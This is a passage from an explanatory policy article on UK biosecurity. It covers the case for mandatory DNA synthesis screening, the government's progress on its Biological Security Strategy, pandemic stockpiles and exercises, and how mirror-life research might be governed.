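That is less comforting for a small DNA provider, which would have to absorb the cost or raise its prices. Hovde and colleagues respond that free, open-source screening tools are available, and that small firms mostly compete on specialised products, for which screening is a minor expense. They also reject the worry that large companies would use a mandate to keep out new competitors. About four companies control much of the bulk market, and Hovde and colleagues think economies of scale keep others out.

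The free screening tools help less with costs than they appear to. Providers interviewed by RAND Europe said that software was not the main expense, and that they spent most of the money on training, labour and customer checks. A company with few orders also has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales. The providers thought smaller firms might need help. The EU study did not fully separate the costs for small and large companies, so it doesn't show how heavy the burden on smaller firms would be.

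Hovde and colleagues have a better suggestion, which is to match compliance requirements to each provider's business. A start-up that designs each order with its customer already knows who the customer is and what the DNA is for. It could document that relationship instead of building the automated system that a large provider needs.

### Does screening miss too much?

In the EU model, nearly two-thirds of attacks would succeed even with a mandate. This is a serious limitation, but the estimated benefits already account for it. A safeguard that stops a third of attacks can be worth its cost if it is cheap and the attacks would be catastrophic.

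*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report from the American think tank IFP, sets a higher threshold for coverage, saying that roughly 80% of commercial providers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. It argues that screening can still work with coverage well below 100%, provided that outsiders don't know which companies screen.

It is hard to say how close the world is to that level. A global map by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science lists 1,000 DNA companies in 81 countries. RAND Europe reports that only 69 of them are known to screen and 16 are known not to, and that the practices of the rest are largely unknown. The share of orders screened appears higher, because the largest companies do screen. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. This matches an industry claim, first made in 2009 and never verified,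 that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium hold about 80% of the market. The uncertainty matters for the cost-benefit case because a mandate adds benefit only by covering orders that companies would not otherwise have screened.

AI could also make the checks less reliable. In a 2025 study that RAND Europe describes, Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to design variants of dangerous proteins, and found that existing screening software did not reliably flag many of them until its developers updated it. The EU model assumes that the rules will keep up with such techniques by promoting better detection software. If the rules fell behind, the benefits would be smaller than predicted. Customer checks would offer some protection, because they can raise doubts about a buyer even when the software doesn't recognise the sequence. But a provider would lose much of that protection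 if it looked closely only at customers whose orders were flagged.

### Would orders simply move abroad?

This objection covers two problems. Honest researchers might buy their DNA in countries with fewer checks, which would cost British companies business. Attackers might also buy their DNA in those countries.

The economic risk appears manageable, at least for the EU. RAND Europe expects a mandate to cause 0.6% of research to stop or leave the EU, and the costs would exceed the benefits only if that share rose above 11%. The estimate is rough, based on interviews and predicted price changes, but the true figure could be many times higher without changing the result. Large international providers also already face similar expectations in several countries, so ordering from abroad would not always avoid the checks.

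An attacker could try to avoid a UK mandate by ordering from abroad. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have no explicit duty to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue. A mandate can reach some foreign sales if it covers buyers as well as sellers. Under the EU model, a researcher who deliberately bought from a non-screening company overseas could face legal penalties. Hovde and colleagues want foreign companies that sell to American customers to meet American screening standards and prove that they do. Rules like these would affect laboratories and companies that want to obey the law, but would do less to stop someone already planning a crime.

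Large markets have more influence over foreign suppliers. American companies hold about 55% of the world market, so many suppliers would have to follow an American rule. RAND Europe estimates that an EU mandate could bring about 50% more benefit if international suppliers applied the same checks to all their customers in response, though it treats this as a plausible scenario and not a forecast. Britain is a smaller market and would probably have less effect on suppliers if it acted alone. It has good reason to match its rules to those of the EU and the United States, so that a company can meet all three with one system, because the UK stands to gain so much from better screening elsewhere.

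## How do Fady's proposals compare with what the UK government has done?

The government has funded work on many of Fady's concerns, but it has not made DNA screening compulsory. Its plans also provide more for vaccines and tests than for the everyday medicines Fady discussed with the Lords.

Those plans come under the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), which aims to make Britain resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030 and a world leader in responsible innovation. The strategy covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and applies to animals and plants as well as people. The government has divided the work into 15 outcomes under four headings: understand, prevent, detect and respond.

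Ministers promised a "Biothreats Radar" to track dangers in real time, regular exercises, a council to work with industry, and support for an international effort to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, leads the strategy and reports to Parliament every year. A senior official oversees it, and departments are responsible for particular outcomes. DSIT was assigned the outcome on responsible innovation, which includes DNA screening.

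### What has the government delivered?

The UK government set itself targets in an implementation report in June 2025. On 14 July 2026, it described its progress in a second report, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report.

| Commitment | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put the Biothreats Radar into operation | 14 departments and agencies use it |
| Hold a national pandemic exercise | Held, with findings due in winter 2026 |
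| Publish a new pandemic strategy | Published on 25 March 2026 |
| Extend rapid genetic testing for respiratory infections from 10 to as many as 30 NHS trusts | 18 NHS sites |
| Put the DNA screening guidance into practice | Uptake surveyed, with a decision on its legal status due within a year |
| Build new national biosecurity laboratories | Interim work under way at Weybridge; Harlow awaiting final approval |

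Ministers said they had made progress on all 15 outcomes and would deliver every medium-term commitment by 2028. This is the government's assessment of its own work, and some of that work is secret. Several of the listed achievements are announcements of future spending, including most of the £1.83 billion for the laboratories.

The report came out in the last days of Keir Starmer's government. Vallance resigned as science minister on 20 July, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then abolished DSIT and moved science and innovation to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the Institute for Government reports. The strategy has survived, and the Cabinet Office was still presenting new work as part of it in October, but the screening decision now falls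 to ministers who did not make the commitment.

### Has Britain moved towards mandatory screening?

The UK government has moved closer to Fady's proposals but had not introduced a mandate by early December 2026. Its 2023 strategy listed customer and sequence checks, and requirements for selling benchtop synthesisers, among the measures ministers might take. In 2024, ministers chose voluntary guidance. Fady and their co-authors then published their cost-benefit analysis, which supported a legal requirement.

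When a parliamentarian asked about that analysis, Vallance replied on 11 February 2026 that DSIT was still monitoring its voluntary guidance. He didn't comment on the analysis's estimates or say whether he favoured a mandate, although CLTR had presented the work to the department the month before.

To measure uptake of the guidance, DSIT and RAND Europe sent one questionnaire to laboratories that use synthetic DNA and another to the companies that provide it. The government said in July that it had surveyed stakeholders and would use the findings to update its approach, but it gave no figures, and the results do not appear to have been published since. (RAND Europe's cost-benefit study for the EU is a separate project.) The figures would help show whether many British providers ignore the guidance, which would mean the voluntary approach has failed, or whether nearly all already follow it,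 in which case a law would add little.

In the same July report, the government promised to decide within a year whether the guidance should become law. It also said it would consider options for legislation to carry out the strategy, including on the risks of AI in biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". A month later, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities.

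The story relied on unnamed sources. A government spokesperson did not confirm a bill, but said of the existing guidance that "we are not standing still". The reply was much warmer than Vallance's answer in February.

No published evidence shows that CLTR's analysis led to the change, although the government committed to a decision within six months of hearing it. Ministers had been considering screening requirements since 2023, the July report does not cite the analysis, and The Star attributes the new interest to growing alarm about AI.

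Other governments are also acting on DNA screening. The European Commission has proposed a mandate, and the White House released a national policy on 5 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American market rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty. British exporters might then have to screen orders even if the UK government does not require it. A UK law would still matter for providers with only British customers, which would not face the same pressure.

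### What about AI tools and biological data?

Britain does not require developers of AI-enabled biological tools to check their users, which is the idea behind managed access. The government has done more about data, publishing guidance in the past year for organisations that hold large amounts of British genomic data. It will consider making that guidance legally binding. According to The Star, ministers are also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large genome datasets. These measures could limit the data developers can use to train new models, but they would not restrict models already in circulation.

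The government's largest new commitment in this area is defensive. On 24 October 2026 it announced an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million of this. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing the rest as computing power, model credits, privileged access and technical help, so the lab will have much less than £300 million to spend on staff and experiments.

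The privileged access is managed access in practice, because it gives a trusted group of defenders capabilities that the companies may not offer to everyone. Fady had discussed AI's defensive uses in the August interview with the Future of Life Institute, but nothing suggests that this influenced the lab.

### Does the pandemic strategy fix the supply problem?

The government's Pandemic Preparedness Strategy fixes part of the problem Fady describes. It sets out plans to 2030, with around £1 billion for health protection. That money has to cover access to vaccines and treatments, better disease surveillance and the ability to test the whole population, so not all of it can go to stockpiles.

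The sum is small beside the cost of a pandemic. In 2023 the government estimated its lifetime spending on Covid-19 at £376 billion, close to the £400 billion Fady used before the Lords. If another pandemic on that scale were certain, £1 billion of preparation would pay for itself by cutting the government's bill by about 0.3%. If the chance of one during the life of the investment were 10%, the preparation would have to cut the bill by about 2.7% to break even. Even that reduction is small, but achieving it depends on spending the money on the right things.

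Fady's evidence to the Lords is a reasonable basis for comparing his proposals with government action. The later interview also covers supply chains, stockpiles and reshoring, but the Future of Life Institute's show notes include only the general argument that governments should plan before crises happen.

Fady wanted Britain to share drug production with its allies, but the UK government has concentrated on building capacity at home. Moderna opened a vaccine centre at Harwell, Oxfordshire, in September 2025 under a partnership that dates from 2022. The centre is designed to produce up to 250 million doses a year. Officials have identified British manufacturers that could supply rapid tests in an outbreak, and a new laboratory should eventually process 13,000 PCR samples in eight hours. Ministers also announced £45 million to strengthen British supply chains in engineering biology.

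All of this would help in a pandemic, but it would not produce gentamicin, the antibiotic Fady used to show how fragile the supply of ordinary medicines can be. Britain has signed agreements with the United States and Japan on research and biological threats, but the July report contains no plan for deciding which ally makes which drug.

Fady also asked for connected databases. The government has built a searchable catalogue of 49 datasets on pathogens and a service through which departments can request each other's data. It plans to add more than 70 further datasets. This is progress on tracking disease, but it would not necessarily help an official who needed to know where the smallpox vaccine was and when it expired. The government would need the same kind of system for its medicines to provide that information.

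Ministers have promised to keep stockpiles of existing vaccines and treatments at target volumes, replenish protective equipment, and sign contracts for more equipment in an emergency. They did not publish the targets in the July report or offer outside experts the greater openness that Fady wanted. Some secrecy may be justified, because a list of shortages would be useful to an attacker, but the government could share more with experts without publishing everything.

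### The cost of being prepared

Because expired stock has to be replaced, the yearly cost of a stockpile depends as much on shelf life as on price. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who funds biosecurity work, made this argument for protective equipment in an interview with Wiblin. If the equipment cost $10 a person and lasted 20 years, it would cost 50 cents per person per year. Equipping Britain's population of roughly 69 million would then cost about $690 million at the start, or about $35 million a year when spread over 20 years. A drug that had the same price but lasted four years would cost five times as much to keep in stock.

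The $10 price is a target, and the sum leaves out storage and distribution. Even so, protective equipment has an advantage over drugs, because a good mask works against many airborne pathogens, including new ones, while a stockpiled antiviral may be useless against a new virus. Hospitals can reduce waste by using common antibiotics before they expire and replacing them, but they can't do this with a smallpox vaccine that almost nobody needs in a normal year.

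Domestic factories avoid the problem of expiry, but somebody has to pay Britain's higher energy and labour costs. A plant used only in emergencies would also stand idle for years and might lose its trained staff. The Moderna deal handles this sensibly, because the centre can make vaccines against Covid-19, flu and RSV (a common respiratory virus) between pandemics. Securing the supply of cheap generic antibiotics is harder, because the NHS would have to pay more for them every year. Fady's plan to divide production among allies would lower that cost, but it relies on them to keep exporting in a crisis.

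### Planning before a crisis

The government's record is strongest here. In Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, thousands of people from ministers to first responders responded to a simulated outbreak over three main days. The organisers invented an enterovirus, a type of virus that usually causes mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. They kept most details secret beforehand so that participants would react as they might in a real emergency.

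It is still unclear how well they reacted, because the government did not plan to publish its findings until winter 2026. The government is also drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" for use against any pandemic pathogen, and preparing plans for each of the five main routes of transmission. Until now, the main health and social care plan has been for respiratory diseases. Having a bill ready would save time in an emergency, though ministers would still have to decide quickly when to use it.

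### Who should govern mirror life?

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things mostly use only one. For example, natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed.

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium. The viruses that kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It might spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment with little to stop it. Nobody has made one, and it might struggle to live on ordinary nutrients, although some nutrients are the same in both forms.

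Fady spent about 21 minutes of the interview on the subject's risks and governance, going by the Future of Life Institute's chapter times. The show notes do not include which rules Fady would support.

Any government would find it difficult to decide which mirror-image research to ban. A ban on all mirror chemistry would end work on individual mirror-image molecules, which are useful in medicine partly because the body breaks them down slowly. A ban on only a complete mirror organism might come too late, because researchers would already have developed most of the methods for making one. Any limit would also have to be international, because a mirror bacterium made abroad could spread to Britain.

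The UK government has not set a limit on mirror biology research. In July it described mirror biology as a longer-term danger and said it would work with experts to understand it and seek agreement with other countries on how to handle it, but it did not propose a ban or a moratorium. UKRI, the public research funder, has recently updated its expectations for research that could be misused. It could refuse to fund the riskiest steps towards a mirror organism without a new law, but this would not restrict private laboratories or researchers with foreign funding.
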